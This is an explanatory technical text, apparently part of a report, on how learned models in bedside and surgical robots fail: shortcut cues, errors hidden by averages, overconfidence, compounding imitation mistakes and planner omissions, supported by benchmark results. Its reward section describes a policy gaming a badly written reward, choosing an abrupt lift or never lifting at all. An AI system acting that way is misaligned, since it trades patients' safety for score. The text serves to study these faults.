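### An accidental cue in place of the elbow

Suppose that in most of the bedside arm's training pictures, the patient's forearm rests on a blue foam wedge whose edge lies directly below the elbow. The edge is straight and has strong contrast, so it is much easier to find than a joint under skin. A model that locates the edge will do well in training and in tests on pictures from the same rooms. Then a nurse slides the wedge six centimetres towards the patient's hand to relieve a pressure sore. The model's estimate of the elbow's position moves with the wedge, even though the elbow hasn't moved.

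Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) describes it as reliance on cues that predict the answer in the training data without causing it, and that stop working when their connection to the answer changes. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) links it to the usual training method's bias towards simple features, such as colour, texture and background, when these are enough to reduce the penalty. The classic example, from 2018, is a model that recognises cows in pastures but may fail to recognise them on beaches.

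More recently, Wang, Czempiel and colleagues (2025) found the same behaviour in operating rooms. In *Mitigating Biases in Surgical Operating Rooms with Geometry*, they trained networks to recognise individual staff members, which is difficult because everyone wears similar gowns. They used two sets of recordings, one of 5 people acting out 10 procedures and a more realistic one with 13 people and real clinicians performing 11 robotic knee operations without real patients. They then mapped which parts of each image had most influenced the networks' answers. In the acted recordings, these were the head and the feet, where street shoes showed below the gowns.

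The network that used colour images was 96.9% accurate on the acted recordings and 73.2% accurate on the realistic ones. When the team trained it in one operating room and tested it in the other, accuracy fell to 47.0%. A network that used three-dimensional shape instead of colour scored about 96%, 86% and 66% on the same three tests. The shoes probably don't explain all of the first drop, because the realistic recordings had 13 people to tell apart and the acted ones had 5. But the network that used shape faced the same increase and lost 10 points, compared with 24 for the one that used colour.

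These networks identified people and did not guide a robot, but a robot that lays out instruments according to who is operating could have the same problem. It might offer the wrong set if the hospital gave everyone the same clogs.

*SpurLens* (2025) tested several language models that accept images and found that they too were highly susceptible to accidental cues, despite being larger and trained on far more pictures. Newer models have since replaced the models it tested, so the size of the effect may have changed.

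This kind of wrong answer can look convincing. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* deals with segmentation, in which a model outlines each object in an image and names it. When a familiar cue changed, the outlines could stay plausible while the names became unstable. A surgical robot might outline a blood vessel neatly but label it a bile duct. The usual scores measure how much the predicted and true regions overlap, and can fail to distinguish a poor outline from a wrong name.

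### Patients hidden by a good average

Test scores are averages too. Suppose the maker tests the pose model on 1,000 pictures, 950 of bare forearms and 50 of bandaged ones. The model locates the elbow correctly in 98% of the bare-forearm pictures and 60% of the bandaged ones, which makes 931 plus 30 correct answers. The maker can truthfully report an accuracy of 96.1%, even though the model has a 40% chance of misplacing the elbow when a patient's forearm is bandaged.

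Limbs under bedding are an obvious group to check, because a bedside robot can hardly avoid them. *Bodies Uncovered* (2021) points out that a caregiver has to move the bedding before washing or dressing someone, treating a wound or repositioning a limb. In *Multimodal Active Measurement for Human Mesh Recovery in Close Proximity* (2023), an assistive robot tried to find the legs of a person with a blanket over their lower body. Its laser scanner measured the broad surface of the blanket, and a filter rejected every detection as too wide to be a human leg.

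Karácsony and colleagues measured how much blankets affect a pose model. They started with ViTPose-B, which other researchers had trained on large public collections, and adapted it using video of people exercising. They trained on six people and tested on a seventh. For the first version, they retrained only the output layers. For the second, they did the same but added computer-generated blankets to some of the video. For the third, they retrained the whole network on the original video.

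They then tested all three versions on 14,715 pictures of people lying in bed. Each pose appears once uncovered and twice under real blankets. The table gives the share of joints that each version placed within a set distance of their true positions. That distance is 5% of the size of a box drawn around the person, or roughly nine centimetres for someone 1.8 metres tall lying straight.

| Test pictures | Output layers retrained | Output layers retrained with artificial blankets | Whole network retrained |
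|---|---|---|---|
| Exercising, no blanket | 98.3% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| Exercising, artificial blanket | 93.3% | 97.7% | 93.5% |
| In bed, no blanket | 81.0% | 79.8% | 79.1% |
| In bed, real blanket | 31.3% | 33.6% | 25.2% |

Karácsony and colleagues acknowledge that part of the fall from 98.3% to 81.0% comes from mismatches such as the two definitions of the hip. Those mismatches can't explain the fall from 81.0% to 31.3%, because the definitions, people and poses are the same in both rows. Karácsony and colleagues suggest that real wards may be easier than these pictures. The people held still under plain blankets, so there were few wrinkles to show where the body was, and some pictures were out of focus or badly exposed. This is reasonable for patients who move around, but less so for one who is sedated.

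Training on images with artificial blankets raised accuracy by 4.4 points on artificial blankets but only 2.3 points on real ones. The smaller gain may be partly due to posture, since only about 2% of the artificial-blanket frames showed people lying down. A maker that tested its model on the same kind of generated images would have measured 97.7% accuracy and might have considered the problem solved.

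The last column also shows a problem with choosing models by their test scores. Retraining the whole network gave the best result on the exercise video and the worst under real blankets. Karácsony and colleagues think the network began to lose what it had learned from the more varied original pictures.

Du and colleagues collected 313 videos of 398 people with limb differences. They tested two models designed for video and scored them from 0 to 100 on each type of joint. Both models scored about 70 on elbows and about 80 on wrists. They scored between 0 and 1.6 on the points where an arm ends after an amputation, and between 12 and 17 on the same kind of points for legs.

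A test restricted to the standard joints would have missed this. The largest version of ViTPose, trained only on COCO, scored 81.5 on the standard joints these same people had, slightly better than the 78.8 it scored on COCO's own pictures. But in one example, a smaller version trained on COCO failed to find the end of a shortened arm and put the missing wrist on the person's torso. A bedside robot arm that used this output would aim its cradle at the patient's body.

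Results for prostheses vary a lot between models. Qi and colleagues trained models on their enlarged dataset, then tested whether they could tell natural, prosthetic and absent joints apart. YoloxPose-L was right 89.0% of the time overall, but only 69.4% for prosthetic joints and 56.6% for absent ones. ViTPose-L reached 92.3% for prosthetic joints and 85.9% for absent ones. Testers therefore have to check each group separately to find out whether a high average hides a weak one.

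Checking a model's accuracy on a rare group is hard because the group is rare in the test data as well. The original test set had only 38 prosthetic elbows, which Qi and colleagues increased to 129. If a model gets 70% of 38 elbows right, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. With 129 elbows, it is about 8 points. Even a maker that reports a separate figure for prosthetic elbows might therefore not know whether the model is right two-thirds or three-quarters of the time.

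### Models that test equally well and behave differently

Most networks start training from random numbers. If the maker of the bedside arm trains its pose model twice from different starting numbers, both models may score 96.1%, but one might make most of its mistakes on bandaged arms and the other on tattooed ones. Researchers call this underspecification, because the data and the test do not determine a single model. Insufficiency of specification is a different problem, in which the maker's written requirements leave something out.

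*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 paper by D'Amour and colleagues as showing that models with equal scores on held-out data can behave differently under stress tests. Medical imaging has the same problem, according to *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), which argues that a difference between two models may come only from their random starts.

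In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues measured how often equally valid models disagree about individual patients. They trained 1,500 models to classify medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and pictures of blood cells. The main experiment had 20 combinations of dataset and network design, each with 50 models that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. All but two of these 1,000 models were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their group, yet models in every group disagreed about some patients. The share of images with conflicting answers ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

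The 50% figure counts every image on which at least one of the 50 models disagreed with the others. Two models picked at random would disagree far less often. Breast ultrasound was also the dataset where accuracy varied most, by up to 16 points within a group. Chance could still explain a spread that wide, which suggests that the test set was too small to separate good models from bad ones. None of these models controlled a robot, but a pose model also starts from random numbers, and the size of the test set also limits how well its developers can tell good versions from bad ones.

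Updates can therefore move errors from one group of patients to another without changing the overall score. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a small network with a larger one for X-rays, accuracy went from 83.0% to 82.8%, but 5.2% of the X-rays went from full agreement among the 50 models to some disagreement, or the reverse. Nurses who have learned to watch the robot closely with bandaged patients would get no warning that, after an update, tattooed patients need the same attention.

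Stress tests can separate such models before delivery. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes several kinds. For the bedside arm, the maker could score bandaged arms separately, test in a second hospital, or slide the foam wedge along the bed while the patient's arm stays still. But somebody has to think of bandages, hospitals or wedges first. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* instead describes a search for the smallest change that makes two candidate models disagree. This search wouldn't reveal a mistake that both models share, and Lockfisch and colleagues found some images that their models consistently got wrong.

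### High confidence in a wrong answer

A robot could in principle stop whenever its model is unsure, provided that the model's stated confidence means something. Classifiers usually calculate confidence with the softmax formula, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 100%:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score for class *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the confidence in that class. Suppose a model classifies a patch of an image as elbow, wrist or bedding, and its scores are 6, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 407.1. The confidence in "elbow" is 403.4 / 407.1, or 99.1%.

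If all three scores double to 12, 2 and 0, the exponentials become about 162,755, 7.4 and 1, and the confidence rises to 99.995%. The order of the classes and the ratio between the scores stay the same. The confidence rises only because the gaps between the scores grow. Adding 100 to each of the original scores would leave the confidence at 99.1%, because the gaps would stay the same.

An unfamiliar image can widen these gaps. Suppose the scores depend only on the contrast along an edge, which the model multiplies by 2 for elbow, by one third for wrist and by 0 for bedding. A typical elbow has a contrast of 3, which gives scores of 6, 1 and 0. Then a lamp shines on a fold in a glossy sheet and produces a contrast of 6, twice the highest in the training pictures. The scores are now 12, 2 and 0, so the model labels the fold an elbow with 99.995% confidence.

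Real networks have many layers and features, but a common type consists of weighted sums and simple switches. If the input moves far enough in one direction, the switches stop changing and the whole network acts like one large weighted sum, so the gaps between scores generally keep growing and confidence rises. An unfamiliar image may instead produce three nearly equal scores and a confidence of about 33%, which would be a useful warning. Either result is possible because the formula has no term for how far an image is from the training data. It also has no option for "none of these" unless the developers add one as a class.

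Many pose models instead calculate a heat map, a grid of scores for where a joint might be, and use the highest score as their confidence. *On the Calibration of Human Pose Estimation* (Gu, Chen and Yao, 2023) found such methods poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence did not match their accuracy. Adjusting the formulas narrowed the gap but couldn't close it, so the paper adds a small network that learns the remaining correction.

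Burton gives a simple test of calibration: among all the objects a model detects with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, an engineer sorts a model's answers into groups of similar confidence and takes the weighted average of the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* answers. A value of zero means that confidence and accuracy match in every group. *Biomechanical Reconstruction with Confidence Intervals from Multiview Markerless Motion Capture* (2025) applies a version of this measure to estimates of body pose, so that users know when to trust them. Lacking true joint positions for the comparison, it uses joints that a detector found in the images. That makes the result partly dependent on another learned model.

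A calibration error of zero can hide poor performance on one group of patients, just as average accuracy can. Suppose the bedside arm's model reports 95% confidence for each of 1,000 elbows. It gets 882 of 900 bare arms right (98%), but only 68 of 100 bandaged arms (68%). Overall, it is right 950 times out of 1,000, or 95%, so its calibration error is zero even though its confidence is 27 percentage points too high for bandaged arms.

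Du and colleagues tested something close to this. If an arm ends above the elbow, it can't also have a natural wrist, so a model should assign higher confidence to the point that exists than to any point the anatomy rules out. Even after training on the new videos of people with limb differences, 20 versions of six pose models did this only 54% to 74% of the time, so they often gave an impossible joint the higher confidence. A robot that ignored every joint below some confidence threshold would sometimes discard the real end of the limb and keep the impossible wrist.

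### From one wrong elbow to the force on the patient

The earlier example of the bandaged patient shows how such an output passes through the rest of the robot. The patient's wrist and elbow are at the same height, 25 centimetres apart. The pose model places the wrist correctly and the elbow 5 centimetres too high, with a confidence of 99.1%.

The camera has passed its own checks. Its images arrive on time, with no dead pixels and a normal exposure, and they show the bandage clearly. The computer confirms that the model's weights are identical to those the maker released. The model places the elbow five centimetres too high, so a plausibility check calculates the forearm's length as √(25² + 5²), or 25.5 centimetres, which is an ordinary length for a forearm. The model's confidence is well above a threshold of, say, 90%.

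The prediction model receives one second of elbow positions, all with the same error. The positions show a limb at rest, so the model predicts that the elbow will stay where it is. The policy therefore sets its target five centimetres too high and, as before, the arm pushes with 30 newtons instead of 15. The force sensor correctly reads 30 newtons, so there is no discrepancy to report.

The 40-newton cap doesn't help either. Lowering it to 20 newtons would have limited this push, but under the profile for heavy limbs the robot should apply exactly 30 newtons for a five-centimetre displacement. Ordinary care can involve large forces too. In *Robust Body Exposure (RoBE)* (2023), a robot pulled blankets off volunteers, and friction at raised knees or upturned feet could be high enough to stop the robot or pull the blanket from its gripper. A force limit has to allow the forces needed for normal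 care, so a wrong movement can use the same forces without exceeding the limit.

A forearm that weighs 1.5 kilograms needs about 15 newtons to hold it up, so the robot's other 15 newtons push it upwards. If the arm is free to move, it rises further than the nurse intended. If the nurse is holding the wrist to wind the dressing, or the patient's shoulder is stiff, the extra force presses on the wound and strains the joint. The next image shows the same bandage, so the model is likely to repeat the error, and the robot is likely to keep pushing.

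The hardware checks in this sequence test whether each part carried out its commands, and every part did. Burton considers established software safety methods poorly suited to detecting errors caused by gaps in the trained model. To detect this error, the robot would need other evidence of the elbow's position, or a detector that flags the bandaged arm as unfamiliar.

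## How learned prediction and motion models fail around patients

A robot that has correctly located a patient's wrist and elbow must still predict where they will be in half a second and decide how to move. Some robots also choose the next step of a task. Learned models can do each of these jobs, and AI faults can occur in any of them. These faults are often harder to recognise than an error in locating the elbow, because whether a movement was wrong may depend on what the patient or nurse did a moment later.

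### Predicting what a patient will do

The bedside arm's prediction model uses one second of past positions to estimate where the wrist and elbow will go next. Other models predict a goal, such as which piece of food a person wants. In *HARMONIC*, Newman, Aronson and colleagues (2018) recorded 24 people using a robot arm in a task designed to imitate assistive eating. The person and the software shared control of the arm, which helps only if the software moves the arm toward the piece of food the person wants.

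One second of movement can fit several intentions. A patient who raises a hand from the blanket may be reaching for a glass of water, helping with the lift or about to push the cradle away, and the first few centimetres of movement can look the same in all three cases.

A common training method handles this badly because it minimises the average squared error. Suppose that when the nurse says "ready", half of all patients raise their forearm by 10 centimetres to help, and the other half leave it where it is. Predicting either 0 or 10 centimetres would be right half the time but give an average squared error of 50. Predicting 5 centimetres gives 25, so the model learns to predict 5, although no patient moves that way. If the policy then sets its target 5 centimetres up, it pushes a still patient's forearm with 15 newtons, the forearm's full weight, and leaves a helping patient's arm unsupported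 5 centimetres above the cradle.

Developers can avoid this by having the model predict several possible futures with a probability for each. The policy then needs a rule for choosing among them, and the probabilities have to be right for the individual patient. Someone recovering from a stroke may start a movement and be unable to finish it. A muscle spasm may give no sign in the preceding second, in which case the model will predict a still arm until the spasm has begun. A forearm moving at 40 centimetres per second travels 20 centimetres in the half-second that the model predicts.

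Patients also react to the robot, and may stiffen or pull the arm away when they see the cradle coming. If the developers trained the model on recordings of people with no robot nearby, it hasn't learned these reactions. A later update that makes the cradle approach faster could therefore make the predictions worse, even with no change to the prediction model.

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction into movement with no separate prediction stage, so a wrong estimate of someone's intention shows up only in what the robot does, for example when it starts moving too soon.

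### How small mistakes compound

In imitation learning, developers train a policy on demonstrations, such as 200 lifts in which a therapist guided the bedside arm. Training penalises the policy whenever its action differs from the therapist's in the same situation.

Suppose the trained policy makes a mistake at 1% of its steps. At ten steps a second, a ten-second lift has 100 steps. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake during the lift is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

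Most of these mistakes would do no harm if the policy carried on normally afterwards, but each one changes the situation it faces next. If the cradle drifts two centimetres towards the wrist, none of the 200 demonstrations shows how to continue, because the therapist always placed it correctly. The policy still outputs a movement, which may take the cradle further from anything in its training data and make another mistake more likely.

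Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this effect can make the extra cost grow with the square of the length of the task. Their bound is

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε

where *J*(π) is the expected total cost of the policy over *T* steps and *J*(π\*) is the expert's. The bound assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the chance that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. That is what a developer measures by testing a policy on demonstrations held back from training.

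The square comes from multiplying two limits. The probability of leaving the expert's path at some point is at most *T*ε, and leaving it can add cost on at most *T* steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 10. Doubling the number of steps raises that limit to 40. With an error rate of 1%, the limit for 100 steps is 100, the highest total cost any policy could have, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

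A bound limits only the worst case, and most tasks will go better. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do show quadratic growth, citing an example by Kääriäinen. In it, a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before and is wrong 1% of the time when the previous item is correct. That rate suggests about one mistake over 100 items, but when the model has to work from its own previous outputs, the paper's formula gives about 29.

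### The standard remedy and its limits

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects demonstrations in the situations that the policy itself gets into. For the bedside arm, it would work like this:

1. The therapist demonstrates some lifts, and the developers train a first policy on them.
2. The policy controls the arm, and the robot records every situation it reaches, including those with a badly placed cradle.
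3. The therapist marks what the right movement would have been in each situation.
4. The developers add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new policy on all of them and repeat the process from step 2.

The improvement depends on how easily a mistake can be corrected. Ross and colleagues prove that a policy with an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself adds an extra cost of at most *uT*ε over *T* steps. *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the therapist could limit the added cost of any mistake to 5, an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps would add at most 0.5, compared with 10 under the earlier bound.

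When a mistake can't be corrected, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound becomes quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no method can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case without further assumptions, even if it can ask the expert questions during training. In care, a cradle two centimetres off is easy to correct, but torn skin or a dislodged drip isn't, and extra demonstrations help only if they prevent the policy from causing such harm.

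Step 2 is also a problem in a hospital, because a half-trained policy has to make mistakes for the therapist to correct. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition, where mistakes don't injure anyone. A maker of bedside robot arms would have to use dummies, simulations or healthy volunteers, which may not react like a patient with a stiff shoulder.

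### A reward that leaves out comfort

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The policy tries different movements, usually in simulation, and training makes those with higher scores more likely. Developers write the formula for the score, which is called the reward. A policy can therefore score very well while doing badly at what the developers wanted.

Suppose the bedside arm gets 100 points for completing a lift, loses 10 points for each second it takes, and loses 100 more if the force exceeds the 40-newton cap. A gentle lift takes six seconds with a peak force of 18 newtons and scores 40. An abrupt lift takes two seconds, peaks at 38 newtons and scores 80. Training will favour the abrupt lift, which is within the force limit but may hurt the patient.

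The obvious correction is to subtract *w* points for each newton of peak force. The gentle lift then scores 40 − 18*w* and the abrupt one 80 − 38*w*, so the gentle lift wins if *w* is above 2. But if *w* is above about 2.2, the gentle lift scores less than zero, and the robot scores higher by never starting the lift. In this example, only weights between 2 and about 2.2 give the intended behaviour, and the developers could easily miss that range.

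Force is also only a proxy for comfort. A 15-newton push may be pleasant for one patient and painful for another with an inflamed joint. Estimating pain from the patient's face would require another learned perception model, which would introduce its own errors.

The abrupt lift comes from an AI fault if the maker's requirements included comfort but the reward did not. If the requirements also omitted comfort, the cause is an insufficiency of specification.

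### Tests with simulated people

Tests of robot policies usually check whether an object ended up in the right place, which leaves out much of what matters near patients. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether the robot responds to a moving person at the right time. It has 13 tasks and more than 650 episodes, almost all of them in simulation. The person plays one of three roles. An instructor points or demonstrates, and the robot has to work out what to do. A collaborator works with the robot on a task, such as handing over an object. An intruder disrupts the robot's work, and the robot has to stay safe and then recover.

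Liu and colleagues tested three policies on a simulated Franka Panda arm: two vision-language-action models, GR00T N1.5 and π0.5, and ACT, an imitation-learning policy that outputs several movements at a time. For each task, they adapted the policies on 50 examples and held back 10 for testing. The table shows each policy's success rate and the range of a combined safety score, where 1 is best.

| Person's role | GR00T N1.5 | π0.5 | ACT | Safety score |
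|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 53.3% | 53.3% | 43.3% | 0.984–0.993 |
| Collaborator | 50.0% | 45.7% | 37.1% | 0.987–1.000 |
| Intruder | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.721–0.735 |

The percentages fit 30 trials with an instructor, 70 with a collaborator and 30 with an intruder. If those were the trial counts, each policy succeeded in three intruder trials, and the true success rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%, which is poor even at the top of the range.

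The policies also failed differently depending on the person's role. With an instructor, they mostly misread the signal or started before the person had finished giving it. With a collaborator, they often attempted the right action too early or too late. With an intruder, they often continued the original plan after the interruption, which brought the robot too close to the person or left the task in the wrong state.

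A bedside robot arm could start lifting while the nurse is still fastening the cradle, support the patient's left arm when the nurse pointed to the right, or continue the lift after the patient has pulled away. Each movement could be appropriate at another moment, so a check on speed and force might not detect anything unusual.

In the intruder tasks, all three policies scored a perfect 1.000 for doing the steps in the required order, but they failed 90% of the time. The robot should have stopped, yielded or changed its plan.

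Liu and colleagues also tested GR00T N1.5 on a physical arm, with 10 trials for each of three tasks. After training on 20 real demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. When they trained it on matching simulated examples before the real demonstrations, it succeeded in 13 of 30, still fewer than half. In the task that involved interference from a person, successes rose from 0 to 4 out of 10.

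The simulation provides limited evidence about patients because a model generated the people's movements and the software approximated contact from the positions of hands and objects, without simulating the physics of touch in detail. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the results as a real-world safety evaluation.

### Tests with real people at a table

*HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is mainly concerned with training data. Most collections of robot demonstrations show a robot working alone, so they contain no examples of it pausing for somebody's hand. The team recorded 10,563 episodes (164 hours) in which one person shared a workspace with a physical two-armed robot that another person controlled remotely. The recordings cover 60 tasks, 20 for each of three roles.

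A collaborator works directly with the robot, for example by lifting objects off a shelf so the robot can dust it. A coworker does a separate job in the same space, such as sorting bottles while the robot sorts cans. A supervisor points to the item the robot should use, such as one of four containers for a bread roll.

Song and colleagues tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 on two tasks from each role, after training them on an average of about 200 episodes per task. For comparison, they trained the same models on demonstrations recorded without a person present. They ran 20 trials for each combination of task, model and training data. A trial counted as a success only if the robot handled the objects correctly, followed the required order, timing or signal, and never hit the person or anything the person was holding.

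Each role again had a typical failure. In collaborator tasks, the robot started its next step before the person had finished. In coworker tasks, it collided with the person. In supervisor tasks, it went to the wrong target despite the person's gesture.

Training with people present improved the results most in the coworker tasks, where the robot had to get out of the way. It made little difference in one supervisor task, choosing a donut, where the written instruction already specified which donut to take, so the robot could succeed without reading the gesture. In the bread task, the instruction also named the container, but training with the gesture still helped. Song and colleagues think it helped because the robot had to pick up the bread before choosing a container, and the gesture was still visible at that point.

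Song and colleagues say that their data substantially reduced the typical failures in all three roles, though they show the size of the reductions only in charts. Their comparison supports this claim for coworkers and supervisors but can't support it for collaborators, because a robot can't practise a joint task alone, so there was no policy to compare against.

A separate experiment gives some evidence for the collaborator role. The team trained π0.5 on other HABIT tasks before teaching it to clean the shelf. After 100 demonstrations of shelf cleaning, it succeeded in 60% of trials. Without the earlier training, it never exceeded 45%, even with 200 demonstrations.

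The HABIT-trained π0.5 succeeded in 91 of 120 trials (75.8%) across the six tasks. Its success rate fell to 65.0% when the person wore colours absent from the training data, and to 64.2% when the person's build differed from that of the person in the training data. Most of the additional failures came from handling objects, such as a slipped grip, but unfamiliar body shapes also led to more misread gestures. This matters in a hospital, where a patient may point weakly, with a tremor or while lying down.

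In another test, two people sorted waste beside the robot. It avoided a collision in 44 of the 46 situations where their paths conflicted. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time, which never occurred in the training data. If the true collision rate were 2 in 46, a robot that encountered 20 such conflicts in a shift would have about a 59% chance of at least one collision. However, 46 events are too few to establish the rate.

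### What the demonstrations have to show

In an early version of the waste-sorting task, the people controlling the robot paused its arms when somebody approached. The policy trained on recordings of these sessions frequently collided with people. Song and colleagues then told the operators to pull the arms back instead, and the new policy learned to move out of the way. Both responses were sensible, and both sets of recordings included people, but only the second set showed the robot moving away from them.

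The policy learned a similar shortcut from the timing of gestures. In early recordings, the person pointed as soon as the instruction arrived, so the policy learned to start moving after the instruction without needing the gesture. Song and colleagues then varied the delay before the gesture by up to 30 seconds, and the new policy waited for gestures that came up to four minutes later.

In the bread task, a policy trained only on HABIT kept waiting for a gesture even when nobody was there to make one. Adding demonstrations recorded without a person solved the problem, and the combined data also gave the best results when a person was present. Makers therefore need training data for both situations, because training a robot not to start too soon may otherwise leave it unable to start when nobody is there.

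HABIT and HRIBench are not clinical trials, and neither included patients. HABIT recorded about ten employees working at a table in one location. Its results are stronger evidence about physical robots, but only HRIBench has a separate role for deliberate interruption. HRIBench therefore provides most of the evidence on robots that continue with a plan after someone interferes.

### A moved camera or a reworded instruction

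A change unrelated to the patient can also disrupt a policy. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) takes a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms and varies one factor at a time. According to *DIVA* (2026), it has 10,030 variants in seven categories, and the official test uses policies trained only on the original tasks. Some variants change the camera's position, angle or field of view, while others reword the instruction without changing the task.

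The table compares the success rates, all from simulation, of two policies from the 2025 tests and MCF-Proto, which *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* introduced in May 2026.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.8% | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% | 66.0% |
| Wording | 23.0% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 98.3% |
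| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| Layout of objects | 28.5% | 74.2% | 82.1% |

Newer policies are much better, but a changed camera or starting position still causes many failures. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* explains that these changes alter which arm movement corresponds to a given position in the image. If somebody bumps the camera above the bed and turns it by three degrees, everything 1.5 metres away appears to move by about eight centimetres. A policy that learned to map image positions directly to arm movements may then aim that far from the patient's elbow.

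MCF-Proto reduces this problem by describing movements relative to a frame of reference that it derives from what the robot currently observes. Other designs have different weak points. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost only 1.6 percentage points when the lighting changed and 0.5 points with a noisy image, but its success rate fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera changed. A maker that tested only lighting and image quality would have missed this weakness.

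*ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports success rates of 96.2% with a changed starting position, 60.9% with a changed camera, 58.4% with a changed layout and 87.8% over all variants. If its test used the standard mix of variants, the overall rate could be at most about 83%, even with a perfect score on image noise. The weakness with cameras and layouts agrees with other tests, but the overall figure may not be comparable with theirs.

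Whether a failure after a bumped camera is an AI fault depends on the specification, which might require the robot to tolerate a three-degree turn or require staff to realign the camera after every knock. A failure on a reworded request is easier to classify as an AI fault, because nurses phrase requests differently and a robot that takes spoken instructions has to cope with ordinary variation.

### Language models that choose the next step

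Some robots use a language model, or a vision-language model that also accepts images, as a planner. The planner receives a request, a description or picture of the scene, and a list of the robot's skills. It chooses the next skill, which a policy or hand-written controller then carries out. With the bedside arm, a nurse might say "lift her arm so I can change the dressing", and the planner might choose "position cradle", then "lift", then "hold".

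If a drip line runs across the patient's forearm, that plan should have started with a request to move the line, even though the plan sounds reasonable and the robot can do each step. The planner can leave this out because the line is hard to see, similar plans in its training data never included one, or it misinterpreted the instruction it was given. Later stages are unlikely to detect the omission, since "lift" is a valid command and the policy may carry it out perfectly.

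Mistakes can also accumulate over the steps of a plan. If the planner chooses correctly 95% of the time and each choice is independent, the chance of getting all six steps of a task right is about 74%. But as with imitation, one bad choice can leave the robot in a situation that makes the next choice harder.

Separating the planner from the movement model makes a robot less sensitive to how an instruction is worded. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a high-level planner interprets the instruction, so rewordings never reach the part that controls the arm. But the same policy failed when the camera changed, so a planner can pick the right step and the movement model can still carry it out in the wrong place.

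HRIBench indirectly indicates how much checking generated plans need. Liu and colleagues used a language model to write the scenarios, including the order in which the person and robot should act, and other software to generate the movements. Only 786 of the 2,000 interactions passed automatic checks and a manual review. The reasons for rejection included steps in an inconsistent order, positions the robot couldn't reach and bodies that passed through objects, so the 61% that failed can't all count as planning mistakes. A research team can discard a bad scenario before using it, but a robot on a ward would need a similar check before each movement.

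A planner working near patients also has to recognise when a step would bring the robot into contact with someone. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) provides simulated data for testing this. The data cover 2,940 episodes in 49 virtual homes, with three human figures and two kinds of task. Each scene has views from four depth cameras and an overhead video.

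The makeup of such data affects what a test can prove. The robot hits a person in 73.4% of the raw episodes, so a model that always predicted "collision" would be right nearly three-quarters of the time. Collisions with the surroundings occur in all of the navigation episodes and none of the others, so a model could predict them perfectly by recognising the type of task, without detecting any collisions. These counts describe the data before the researchers drew their test sample, and a balanced sample would remove both problems.

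In surgery, the closest evidence is on how well models recognise what is happening, which a planner must do before it can choose the next step. The general-purpose models tested in *Surg-R1* fell back on common combinations in unfamiliar scenes. A planner that did the same could propose the usual next step just when the surgeon had good reason to depart from it. No robot carried out the models' answers in that study, so it doesn't show how often this would lead to a wrong movement.

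## Why failure-rate and redundancy calculations miss AI faults

Engineers can often estimate a machine's reliability before it is used, because they know how often its parts break. The usual calculation assumes that each part fails at a steady rate per hour and that a duplicate is unlikely to fail at the same time. These assumptions suit motors and sensors, but not a pose model that misplaces a bandaged elbow even though every part works.

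### The calculation for a physical part

Suppose one of the bedside arm's torque sensors has a failure rate of one per million hours of operation. If that rate is constant, the chance that the sensor survives for *t* hours is

*R*(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*)

where λ is the failure rate. Over 2,000 hours, about a year of day shifts, λ*t* is 0.002, so the sensor has a 99.8% chance of lasting the year. A maker with 1,000 of these sensors in use can expect about two to fail.

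A constant rate implies that an old sensor is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one, which is only roughly true. Failures tend to be common at first because some parts have manufacturing defects, then level off and rise again as parts wear out. Engineers call this the bathtub curve. The formula describes its flat middle, so it works if the maker tests parts before delivery and replaces them before they wear out.

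When several parts must all work, their failure rates add up. If the arm's force cap needs a torque sensor, a controller board and a brake, with failure rates of one, two and one per million hours, the chain has a rate of four per million hours. Its chance of running for the year without a failure is 99.2%.

### Performance levels, self-tests and duplicated channels

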